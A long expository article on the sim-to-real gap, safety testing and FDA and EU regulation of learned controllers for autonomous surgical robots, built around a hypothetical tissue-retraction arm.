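Many simulators treat tissue as a mesh of springs. Real tissue stiffens as it stretches, loses tension when held at a constant length, and eventually tears. Contact is also hard to simulate, because a wet, fatty flap slips out of a gripper sooner than a dry one. Instrument cables stretch with use, so the tip may be a millimetre from the position calculated from the motor readings.

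Delay can make a good policy overshoot, and a simulator without the delay would never show this. Suppose the camera shows the arm 1 mm off target and the policy corrects the error in one move, but the image is two decisions old. The policy makes the same correction twice more before the camera shows the result of the first, and the arm ends up 2 mm too far.

Real images differ from simulated ones in lighting and reflections, and bleeding and smoke change them further. Blood tends to appear when something has already gone wrong, so the images may least resemble the training images when it is most important for the arm to locate the vessel. Patients also differ from each other, so even a perfect simulator of one patient could be inaccurate for another.

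*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends reporting separate gaps for observation, dynamics and actuation. For the retraction arm, these would cover the images, the tissue, and the motors and cables. A single success rate can't show which gap needs work.

### Simulated and real results

In an early surgical example, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a policy to pull on gauze while the robot cut a pattern in it. *A New Tensioning Method using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Surgical Pattern Cutting* (2019) explains that the policy moved the pulling arm in 1 mm steps and learned through trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of proximal policy optimisation. The score was the area of mismatch between the intended pattern and the actual cut. The policy beat conventional methods by that measure, but the score didn't measure how hard the arm pulled, and some runs on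 the real robot ended in entanglement.

Renedo-Alonso and colleagues report that the arm held the gauze at the same point throughout the cut, which limits the policy to simpler patterns. They describe the simulator as a finite-element model, which divides the material into small elastic pieces, while *A New Tensioning Method* describes it as a mesh of point masses. Judging how well the simulator represents tissue would require knowing which description is right.

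In later transfers from the simulator, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of about 50 percentage points for Scheikl and colleagues' tissue retraction to a rise of ten points for Yao and colleagues' guidewire.

*SimRetract* gives a more detailed comparison, although its robot learned by imitation. The researchers trained several versions of the policy, most with one part of the method left out, and tested each 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real robot beside an abdominal phantom.

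| Version | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, real | Retraction kept, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Half the training data | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No image mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The mask blacks out everything in the image except the retractor. Without it, the policy had the third-best grasp rate of eight versions in simulation and the worst on the real robot. A developer who compared the versions only in simulation could easily have dropped the mask.

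The version without recovery practice had the smallest gap in grasping, two points, but lost the retraction in two-thirds of its real trials. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise points out that a robot can keep placing objects accurately after transfer while breaking its force limits. A developer therefore has to measure the gap for each safety property. The simulator used here could not have helped with force on tissue because it contained no deformable tissue.

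The results also depended on the instrument. The full method kept the retraction in 64% of trials with an unfamiliar retractor that had a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with one that had a round handle.

### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator from one training episode to the next. For the retraction arm, the software might randomly vary the tissue stiffness between 0.1 and 0.5 newtons per millimetre, along with the friction, lighting and camera delay. A policy that does well across all these versions is less likely to depend on one wrong value. Some methods start from measured values and widen or narrow each range according to how well the policy performs at its edges.

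Wider training seems to help. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, policies from the last stage of training transferred better to a real quadrotor and a cart balancing a pole than policies from the first stage, which were safe over a smaller region in simulation.

Randomising a simulator's parameters covers only the variation that its designers thought to include. Varying tissue stiffness, for example, does not prepare a robot arm for a scar that joins a tissue flap to a vessel. Even well-chosen ranges can miss many patients. If each of ten ranges covers 90% of patients, and the properties are independent, only about 35% of patients fall inside all ten.

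*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomisation as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its method adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators disagree about what will happen next, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. Disagreement is a useful warning, but if every simulator leaves out a patient's scar tissue, they will all agree on a wrong prediction.

The mask in *SimRetract* removes background variation instead of covering it in training. Because the policy never sees the background, it can't react badly to an unfamiliar one, but it also can't react to bleeding around the retractor.

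### From phantom to patient

Developers can test a controller in increasingly realistic settings, each of which reduces some uncertainty. The trial counts in this table are invented. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the injury rate if the trials are independent and none causes an injury.

| Setting | Uncertainty it reduces | What remains | Trials | Injury rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
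| Simulation | Software errors, obvious faults in the policy | Whatever the simulator leaves out | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| Phantom | Motors, cables, delay, real cameras | How tissue slips, stretches and tears | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Tissue outside the body | Stiffness, tearing, differences between specimens | Blood flow, breathing | 30 | 9.5% |
| Living animal | Bleeding, breathing, damage that appears later | Human anatomy and disease | 5 | 45% |
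| First human use | Human anatomy and disease in selected patients | Rare anatomy, other hospitals and surgeons | 10 | 26% |

As testing moves from the simulator toward the patient, trials become more realistic but much scarcer, and each bound applies only to its own setting. A million simulated procedures without a failure do not lower the 45% bound for living animals unless the developer can show how the simulated and animal results are related.

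A more realistic test setting can also introduce new differences from the patient. A healthy young pig bleeds and breathes, but it lacks human anatomy and scars from earlier surgery. A developer might therefore also test on human cadavers, which have the right anatomy but no blood flow.

Results can differ even between two phantoms. Robohub's *autonomous robot surgery on deformable tissue phantoms* describes earlier work at the University of California, Berkeley, that did not use reinforcement learning. The robot removed fragments from a soft three-dimensional phantom in 96% of 50 trials, but cut a circle from a flat sheet in 70% of 20 trials.

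*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* proposes a laboratory stage between simulation and deployment. An action filter blocks unsafe moves while the policy explores in the laboratory, and a statistical theorem then gives a lower limit on the policy's expected performance in the real setting. For surgery, the laboratory stage could use tissue specimens, but the limit would hold only if the specimens were representative of the patients.

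### Judging a simulator's credibility

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling uses much the same framework. The developer begins with the *question of interest*, such as whether the retraction arm injures fewer than one patient in 1,000. The developer then describes the *context of use*, which covers what the simulator contributes to the answer and what other evidence there is. *Model risk* combines the simulator's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The higher the model risk, the better the evidence for the simulator has to be.

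That evidence has three main parts:

1. *Verification* checks that the software solves its equations correctly. If the simulated pull is 1.8 newtons with a coarse mesh and 2.1 with a fine one, the developer can't yet use the simulator to check a limit of 2 newtons.
2. *Validation* compares the simulator's predictions with measurements, preferably on specimens that nobody used to set its parameters.
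3. *Uncertainty quantification* works out how much the inputs could change the result. If stiffness is 0.3 newtons per millimetre, give or take 0.05, a 6 mm pull takes between 1.5 and 2.1 newtons.

The developer also has to show that the validation is relevant to the context of use. Accurate predictions for 5 mm pulls on healthy pig tissue are weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for 20 mm pulls on scarred human tissue.

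A simulator used only for training can have a low model risk, even though the robot works beside an artery. An error in the simulator may produce a bad policy, but independent trials on tissue can still reveal this. A simulator used for testing has much more influence if its results replace most of those trials. An error in that simulator could lead the developer to approve an arm that tears vessels, so the developer has to validate the simulated properties that affect injury, including the point at which tissue tears.

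The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not cover neural network simulators, so developers need another way to justify relying on one.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

Testing a policy in the same simulator used to train it can miss dangerous behavior, because training adapts the policy to the simulator's errors and the test repeats them. Suppose simulated tissue tears at 4 newtons but real tissue tears at 3. A policy that learns to pull with 3.5 newtons will pass every simulated test but tear real tissue. Testing on new simulated patients won't reveal the problem if their tissue also tears at 4 newtons.

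*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an extreme case of policies failing outside the simulators they were trained in. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how a four-legged robot moves, then trained walking policies inside these learned simulators, where at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When the robot's movement followed physics instead of the networks' predictions, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

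The learned simulators were accurate on recordings not used to train them, so they would have passed an ordinary validation test. But none of the 10,000 recorded moments was a fall, and the failed policies had moved into situations far from those in the recordings. Similarly, a simulator fitted to recordings of careful surgery could be accurate for gentle pulls even though its data included no examples of tissue tearing.

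A second simulator can reveal some of these errors. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a drone policy by moving it from its training simulator to a more realistic one with separate flight-control software. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle's zone rose from an average of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate. A larger margin may work for a drone, but a margin of 97 mm would keep a surgical tool out of most of the abdomen.

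The drone had no intrusions in real flights, but these covered only a tenth of the same cases.

Testing a policy in a second simulator helps only if the two simulators have different errors. If both developers take the force at which tissue tears from the same faulty measurement, an unsafe policy can pass in both.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials can make a small real test more precise if the developer pairs the two. For each real specimen, the developer measures its shape and stiffness, sets the simulator to match, and runs the same frozen controller on both. The estimate is then

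simulated mean + average of (real result − simulated result)

where the first term comes from a large number of simulated runs and the second from the pairs.

Suppose the arm's peak pull averages 1.40 newtons over 10,000 simulated patients. In 20 pairs of real and simulated trials, the real pull is on average 0.15 newtons higher, so the estimate for real patients is 1.55 newtons. If real pulls vary between specimens with a standard deviation of 0.30 newtons, the average of 20 real trials alone has a standard error of 0.067 newtons. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10 newtons, the paired estimate has a standard error of about 0.023 newtons. Matching that precision without pairing would take about 180 real trials.

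The second term corrects the simulated average, however wrong it is. But the 20 specimens must represent the patients, and the simulated patients must include the same mix of cases as the specimens. The simulator also has to predict which specimens need a harder pull. If real and simulated pulls vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5, the differences vary more than the real pulls do, and pairing makes the estimate less precise than one from the real pulls alone.

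Pairing helps much less with rare injuries. If none of the 20 pairs includes an injury, simulated or real, the average difference is zero and the formula returns the simulated rate. Real tissue could still tear where simulated tissue doesn't in up to 14% of cases, even though the estimate looks very precise.

*SimRetract* used different retractor positions in its simulated and real tests, so the researchers could compare only averages, not paired trials. That comparison is uncertain because, with 50 trials in each setting, the four-percentage-point drop in grasping success has a 95% interval from roughly a 15-point loss to a 7-point gain.

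The real trials were paired, with photographs used to recreate each retractor position for every version of the policy. When both the full version and the one without recovery practice grasped the retractor, only the full version kept the retraction in 17 cases, and only the other version did in one. This is strong evidence that the full version is better, but 50 trials provide little information about rare failures.

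*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) separates the simulator error that randomised real experiments can identify from an error in the model's parameters that further experiments can't remove.

### Safety bounds after simulator training

Some theorems bound the real-world cost of a policy trained in simulation, but each has to assume something about how far the simulator and the real world can differ. According to *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier methods were safe only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. Its own method allows those dynamics to change, under assumptions the paper calls mild.

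*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a short list of numbers, which the software estimates from real data. The paper's bound is

average cost ≤ d + L × ε(N)

where d is the cost limit in training, ε(N) the expected error of the estimate after N real samples, and L the most that the cost can change per unit of error. If d is 0.01 injuries per procedure, L is 0.1 and the error is 0.05, the bound is 0.015.

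The theorem assumes that the policy met its limit in every environment of the training family, and that the real environment belongs to this family. A developer could check the second assumption by pulling on fresh specimens and recording the force and movement. The developer would then fit the simulator to the first half of each pull and predict the second half. If no simulator setting predicts the force to within measurement error, that specimen lies outside the family. Even if every specimen passes, the next patient could still fall outside it.

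As and colleagues instead assume a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real dynamics, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. This measure suits tissue fairly well because it treats a prediction that is off by 0.1 mm as a small error. A developer could estimate the distance by repeating the same small pull on the tissue and comparing the predicted and measured positions. But the limit must hold in every situation, and no finite set of pulls can test them all.

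*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if a developer has only scattered measurements and assumes nothing about the model's error between them, any method that is always correct must either refuse to answer or allow errors of unlimited size. The developer needs a limit on how fast the error can change, and must get it from a source other than those measurements.

This is the same smoothness assumption, applied to the simulator's error instead of the force. For tissue, the limit might come from separate laboratory tests that stretch many specimens until they tear, and it would apply only below the tearing point.

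Small mismatches can also add up to a useless bound. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, measure the mismatch by how much the probability of any next event can differ between simulator and reality. If runs start in the same way and the cost is at most 1 per step, the average discounted cost can differ by up to

γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the average mismatch per step. With γ at 0.99 and a mismatch of only 0.1%, this comes to 9.9, which is useless for a limit of 0.01 injuries.

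Tangri and Calliess avoid having to know the mismatch. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that the developer already has a safe policy working in the real environment, and tests a new policy from the simulator before it acts there:

1. The safe policy runs in the real environment, and the software records its actions and costs.
2. The software weights each cost by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions up to that point. If the old policy chose a pull with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, that decision contributes a factor of 1.2.
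3. From the weighted costs, the software calculates an upper limit on the new policy's average cost. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.
4. The developer deploys the new policy only if this upper limit is below the permitted cost.

The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, although a poor simulator makes it harder to find a policy that passes the test. The guarantee also covers an unlimited series of updates, because the tests' permitted error probabilities add up to a fixed total.

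Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each and a total permitted error probability of 10%. A second simulator stood in for the real environment. Dejavu stayed within its permitted error probability on all three tasks and achieved higher reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. Constrained policy optimisation achieved the highest reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

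On tissue, the developer would have to check the weights instead of the simulator's mismatch. Over the retraction arm's 6,000 decisions, a new policy that is 1% more likely to choose each recorded action gets a weight with 26 digits. Dejavu caps the weights, and the calculated cost can be too low when the cap takes effect. The software can detect this because the average weight then falls below 1.

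The safe policy must also sometimes choose the actions that the new policy prefers. If it always made the same move, its data would give no information about any other, so the arm would have to vary its pulls at random inside patients.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. Suppose the permitted rate is one injury per 1,000 procedures and the new policy causes no injuries. Even if no weighted cost exceeds 1, the test needs about 6,000 recorded procedures at 95% confidence. That is twice as many as a direct test of the new policy would need, but a policy already known to be safe would perform them.

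## What regulators ask for

Before a manufacturer can sell a surgical robot, an outside reviewer has to accept its evidence. In the United States the reviewer is the FDA, and in the European Union it is usually a *notified body*, an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess medical devices. Reviewers judge whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither US nor EU device law requires a formal proof or sets a maximum failure rate, so the manufacturer has to choose its own safety claim and persuade the reviewer that tests, design measures and clinical data support it.

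### Reasonable assurance

US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and a federal regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, defines both terms. A device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if a significant portion of the patients it is meant for will get clinically significant results.

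Safety in this sense means weighing a device's benefits against its harms. Suppose the retraction arm tears a vessel in one procedure in 2,000, but the steadier view it provides prevents an equally serious injury in one procedure in 500 (again, invented numbers). The arm could meet the standard. An arm that tore a vessel in only one procedure in 100,000 could still fail if it brought no benefit.

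The regulation also lists what counts as valid evidence: controlled and partly controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Mathematical proof is not listed. A manufacturer can still submit a proof as support, as it would a bench test, but must explain how the proved property relates to patient harm.

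### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most devices that need a review go through one of three routes.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the *predicate* |
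| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance, with controls that will apply to all devices of that kind |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance for this particular device, usually with clinical trials |

Surgeon-operated robots have mostly taken the first route. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a workshop notice, describes them as Class II. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986* (2026) records a recent clearance for Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robots. The FDA received the application on 12 December 2025 and found the device substantially equivalent 89 days later. The company had 198 other such clearances.

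To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. It would be hard to show that the retraction arm raises no different questions. Existing robots also hold tissue aside, but a surgeon chooses their movements. A reviewer would have to ask what the arm does when nobody has chosen the movement, which was not a question for the older robots. De Novo or premarket approval would therefore be more likely.

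Safety can also worsen over a chain of comparisons. If each new robot caused 10% more injuries than its predicate, a trial with a few hundred patients would almost certainly miss the difference, but after five generations the injury rate would be 61% higher. In the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, guidance on choosing a predicate and guidance on using clinical data in 510(k) applications were still "under construction".

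A petition that Northeastern University School of Law (2026) published challenges one 510(k) clearance. In December 2025 the FDA allowed the manufacturer of the da Vinci SP robot to add nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes breast tissue but keeps the nipple, to the robot's uses. The petitioners argue that this new use lacks long-term safety data, and they want the FDA to withdraw it. They also want the FDA to restore two warnings about robotic mastectomy that the agency removed in 2024. Whether or not they are right about this robot, a familiar machine can need new evidence for a new operation. For example, a retraction arm with a good record in gallbladder surgery would meet different vessels and stiffer tissue in the bowel.

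The FDA can use the De Novo route to set requirements for a new kind of robot. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024) summarises the FDA's decision on a miniature robot from Virtual Incision, which surgeons use to remove part of the colon. The FDA made clinical performance testing one of the *special controls*, the conditions that every device of that kind must meet. It also required clinical testing after the robot reached the market and a training programme for users and hospitals.

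Later manufacturers can then use the first device as a predicate, so the first learned controller to go through De Novo could determine what evidence they have to provide. If the special controls included force tests on scarred tissue, competitors would have to run those tests too. If the controls required only a success rate, the FDA could find it difficult to demand more from the next applicant.

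The classes may suit such a device poorly. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that regulators designed the classes for devices with fixed functions, and that instruments combining hardware, software and artificial intelligence create new difficulties.

### Thirty patients

Clinical trials of surgical robots can be small. The trial behind the authorisation of Ottava, Johnson & Johnson's surgeon-operated robot, had 30 patients. If none of 30 patients suffers a particular injury, the injury's true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. An injury that affects one patient in 100 would not occur in 74% of trials of this size.

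Much larger trials would still miss rare injuries. Mullens and colleagues found a bile duct injury rate of 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery. If a robot doubled that rate, a trial would need about 10,200 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

A small trial is easier to defend when a surgeon operates the robot. The surgeon has years of experience with the operation and can adapt when the anatomy looks unusual, so the trial mainly has to show that the robot carries out the surgeon's choices properly. A trial of the retraction arm would also have to test the policy's own choices. With thirty patients, the policy would make 180,000 decisions but encounter only 30 different anatomies, and most of its serious mistakes would probably depend on the anatomy.

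### The draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026, according to its log, *CDRH New* (2026). The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes it as apparently the first formal guidance on these devices from the agency's device centre, although surgical robots reached US hospitals in 1992. FDA guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, but manufacturers who depart from it can expect questions.

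The draft is 50 pages long. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists its main subjects:

- system stability and latency, which is the delay between a command and the movement
- motion and position control of the instruments
- visualisation, software, wireless technology and cybersecurity
- sterilisation
- clinical data, labelling and training

Several of these matter just as much for a learned controller. For example, the retraction arm has to stay further from the vessel when latency delays its camera images. But a test of position control measures only how accurately the instrument follows commands. An arm can pass that test and still move into the vessel if the policy commands it to.

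The draft covers remotely controlled, software-driven systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. Medmarc adds that the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to the excluded systems.

The retraction arm partly fits both descriptions. The draft would cover it because a surgeon supervises it, but could exclude it because it chooses its own movements. A manufacturer would have to ask the FDA which description applies. The thrombectomy robots that ARPA-H is funding are a clearer case. A robot that steers a catheter to a clot by itself would fall outside the draft both because it acts autonomously and because the draft excludes interventional catheters.

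RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and evaluation by simulation.

The request about testing is the most important one for learned controllers, because the cost of an application depends largely on which tests the FDA thinks simulation can replace. Clearer advice from the FDA on how its existing framework for computer models applies to surgical robots would help.

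*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version of the guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which begins in October 2026. The guidance was still in development in the agency's plans for the 2026 fiscal year.

### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA is still collecting views on the systems that the draft leaves out. It scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026, open to manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public, in person or online. According to the FDA's announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the workshop is meant to improve understanding of users' experience and exchange ideas to support the evaluation of benefits and risks.

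Medmarc lists four subjects for discussion: terminology, the key technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks of autonomy and remote operation, and future policy, including policy for devices not yet on sale. The terminology is still unsettled. Researchers place the same bone-milling robots at different levels of autonomy, and a manufacturer can't tell which rules apply to an "autonomous" robot until the FDA defines the word.

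The announcement groups together two kinds of robot with different hazards. The main new risk in remote surgery is a slow or broken connection, which engineers can measure directly, whereas the main new risk with an autonomous robot is a bad decision, which may occur only in unusual patients. A robot can have both risks, for example if it switches to autonomous control when the connection fails.

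Under a 2026 executive order, federal agencies are replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Both terms now appear on the FDA's pages, so a search for only one may miss relevant developments.

### Closed-loop control and AI software

The FDA's older guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control*, finalized in 2023 (Citeline, *Four More Guidance Documents Released*), covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment without waiting for a clinician. For example, a device might measure blood oxygen and change a ventilator's settings. The FDA recommends that developers examine how differences between patients, faulty sensors and disturbances affect the controller, and that they plan a fallback mode.

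The retraction arm also works in a closed loop, but it controls a tool and the pull on a flap, not a physiological variable such as blood oxygen or blood pressure. The guidance was not written with the arm in mind, but its questions still apply. The question about fallback is harder to answer for the arm than for many of the devices the guidance covers. A ventilator, for example, can return to its last manual setting, but the arm has no equally simple fallback.

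The FDA's January 2025 guidance on software that uses artificial intelligence is still a draft. The agency moved the final version from its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 to its top priorities for 2027. Meanwhile, it has kept authorising AI-enabled devices, and ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, puts the total at more than 1,600. None of the surgical robots among them is known to run a policy trained with reinforcement learning, so these authorisations are little guide to how the FDA would review one.

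RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* describes some comments on the AI draft. The American Medical Association welcomed the draft's recommendations on labelling and on telling doctors how well a device performed in validation, and urged the FDA to finalise it. Another group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after a product reaches the market but doesn't require it.

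### A grid of autonomy and consequence

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It includes a way of grading risk that could also suit robots. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that one axis has four steps of independence:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
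2. It gives information that directs someone to act.
3. It acts under supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. The further a function lies along the two axes, the more evidence the FDA would expect. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example from the low end of the first axis and software that prescribes medication by itself as an example from the high end.

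Unlike the levels of surgical autonomy, this grid takes account of danger as well as independence.

The retraction arm's errors can have severe consequences, so its classification depends mainly on whether it acts under supervision. Another summary, Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), contrasts continuous supervision by a clinician with fully autonomous action. The surgeon watches the arm continuously but may react too slowly to stop it, so a manufacturer that wants credit for supervision should have to show that surgeons can intervene in time.

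The grid is not a rule. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper sets no regulatory expectations. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) finds it unclear how developers should use a square on the grid to choose particular tests, or how the squares correspond to Classes I, II and III.

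The paper also applies only to devices with generative AI integral to their function. A small policy network that turns distances into movements would not normally count, but a robot whose movements depend on a language-based planner, like the one in *SRT-H*, might.

### European device law

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has four classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body has to assess the device or the manufacturer's quality system, with closer scrutiny in the higher classes.

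The classification rules put a reusable hand-held retractor in Class I because they have a special category for simple surgical instruments that are not connected to a powered device. The retraction arm has a motor, so it can't use that category. It enters the body through a surgical opening for a short time, so it would normally be at least in Class IIa.

The device could also fall into a higher class. Surgical devices made specifically for direct contact with the heart, the major vessels near it or the arteries of the brain are in Class III, so a robotic thrombectomy catheter would be too. Another rule puts closed-loop treatment devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A manufacturer and its notified body would have to decide whether this rule covers an arm that measures its distance from a vessel and reacts to the result.

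Devices of every class must meet the general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. They must choose risk controls in the same order as ISO's guidance, starting with safe design. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

For devices with software, the annex requires repeatability, reliability and performance in line with the intended use. A frozen policy with its randomness switched off is repeatable in the narrow sense that the same input always produces the same action. But in the colonoscopy study by Corsi and colleagues, a small change in the brightness of one square turned a safe choice into a forbidden one. A repeatable network could therefore treat two almost identical patients differently, so the manufacturer also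 has to test how small changes in the input affect the network's choices.

The regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device. For Class III devices, this normally includes a clinical investigation in patients, with exceptions such as some modified versions of devices already on the market. The regulation does not specify how many patients an investigation needs.

### The AI Act

In Europe, a learned controller also comes under the AI Act of 2024. The act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in the act. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, so a learned policy in a device of Class IIa or above would normally be high-risk.

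The act's risk management duties come closest to requiring a number. Developers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For the retraction arm, a threshold might be fewer than one contact with the vessel in 1,000 procedures. The act sets neither the threshold nor how confident the developer must be that the system meets it. A developer could report no contacts after 100 trials or after 2,995, but only the larger number of trials could support the 1-in-1,000 threshold at 95% confidence.

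High-risk systems must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. Developers can make a system robust through measures such as backup systems and plans for failure, so an action filter or a slipping grip could count towards the robustness requirement.

The third duty is human oversight. The people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to override it or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

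The last condition is hard to meet for the retraction arm, because neither freezing nor letting go is reliably safe. A button that only cuts the power would not be enough, so the manufacturer would need a safe fallback action for the button to trigger.

*MDCG 2025-6*, a set of questions and answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, explains how the AI Act and EU medical device law fit together. Both apply to the same product, but the manufacturer can combine the documents and procedures they require, and one assessment by the notified body can cover both. A device's medical class helps determine whether the AI Act's duties apply, but high-risk status under the Act doesn't move the device into a higher class.

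Manufacturers of medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to meet the act's duties for AI in regulated products. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The law also postponed the duties for high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027.

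A revision of the device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list, and most of the act's high-risk duties would then stop applying to them directly. The Commission would instead take those duties into account when it made detailed rules under device law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law. A manufacturer planning a learned surgical robot for 2028 should keep the evidence on thresholds and oversight in any case, because a notified body could reasonably ask for it under the device regulation.

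### What the technical standards add

Laws describe safety in general terms, and technical standards specify the design work and tests. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but doing so is usually the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer. The FDA keeps a list of the standards it recognises, which it last modified in August. In Europe, a device that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for a law is presumed to meet the matching requirement.

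| Standard | Subject | A question for the retraction arm |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Basic safety of electrical medical equipment | Is the patient still safe if the force sensor breaks? |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots in particular | Can the arm move when nobody intends it to? |
| IEC 62304 | Development and maintenance of medical software | Did the team specify, design and test the action filter properly? |
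| IEC 60601-1-10 | Controllers that regulate a physiological variable | How far does the arm overshoot, and what happens after a fault? |

IEC 60601-1 requires equipment to stay safe after any single fault. If a robotic arm's policy and action filter share one camera, the arm would therefore need a second source of information or a physical limit that works without the camera. IEC 80601-2-77 supplements these general rules with requirements for robotically assisted surgery.

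The idea of a single fault fits a neural network less well. Engineers traditionally ask what happens when a wire breaks or a sensor sticks, but a policy can steer towards a hidden vessel while every component works as designed. A manufacturer should therefore assume that the policy will sometimes take bad actions, and analyse these as well as hardware faults.

IEC 62304 sorts software into Class A, B or C by the harm it could contribute to, with C for death or serious injury, and requires more documentation and checking in the higher classes. When manufacturers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail, so a good test record can't lower the class.

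A safeguard outside the software can lower the software's safety class. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers may take account of hardware or an independent software system that keeps the risk acceptable when the main software fails. If a slipping grip and an independent filter together prevented every serious injury the policy could cause, the policy could fall into a lower class, but the filter would need the strictest treatment. This favors the arrangement that makes the most technical sense, a complicated network inside a simple, well-tested guard. The manufacturer still has to show that the guard is independent and that the guard's model of the tissue is good enough.

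IEC 62304 is less useful for the policy itself. It is built around written requirements and software that engineers divide into parts, review and test. Engineers can do this for the code that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour comes from its learned weights. A team could follow every step in the standard and still train the policy in a simulator where no vessel ever lies under fat.

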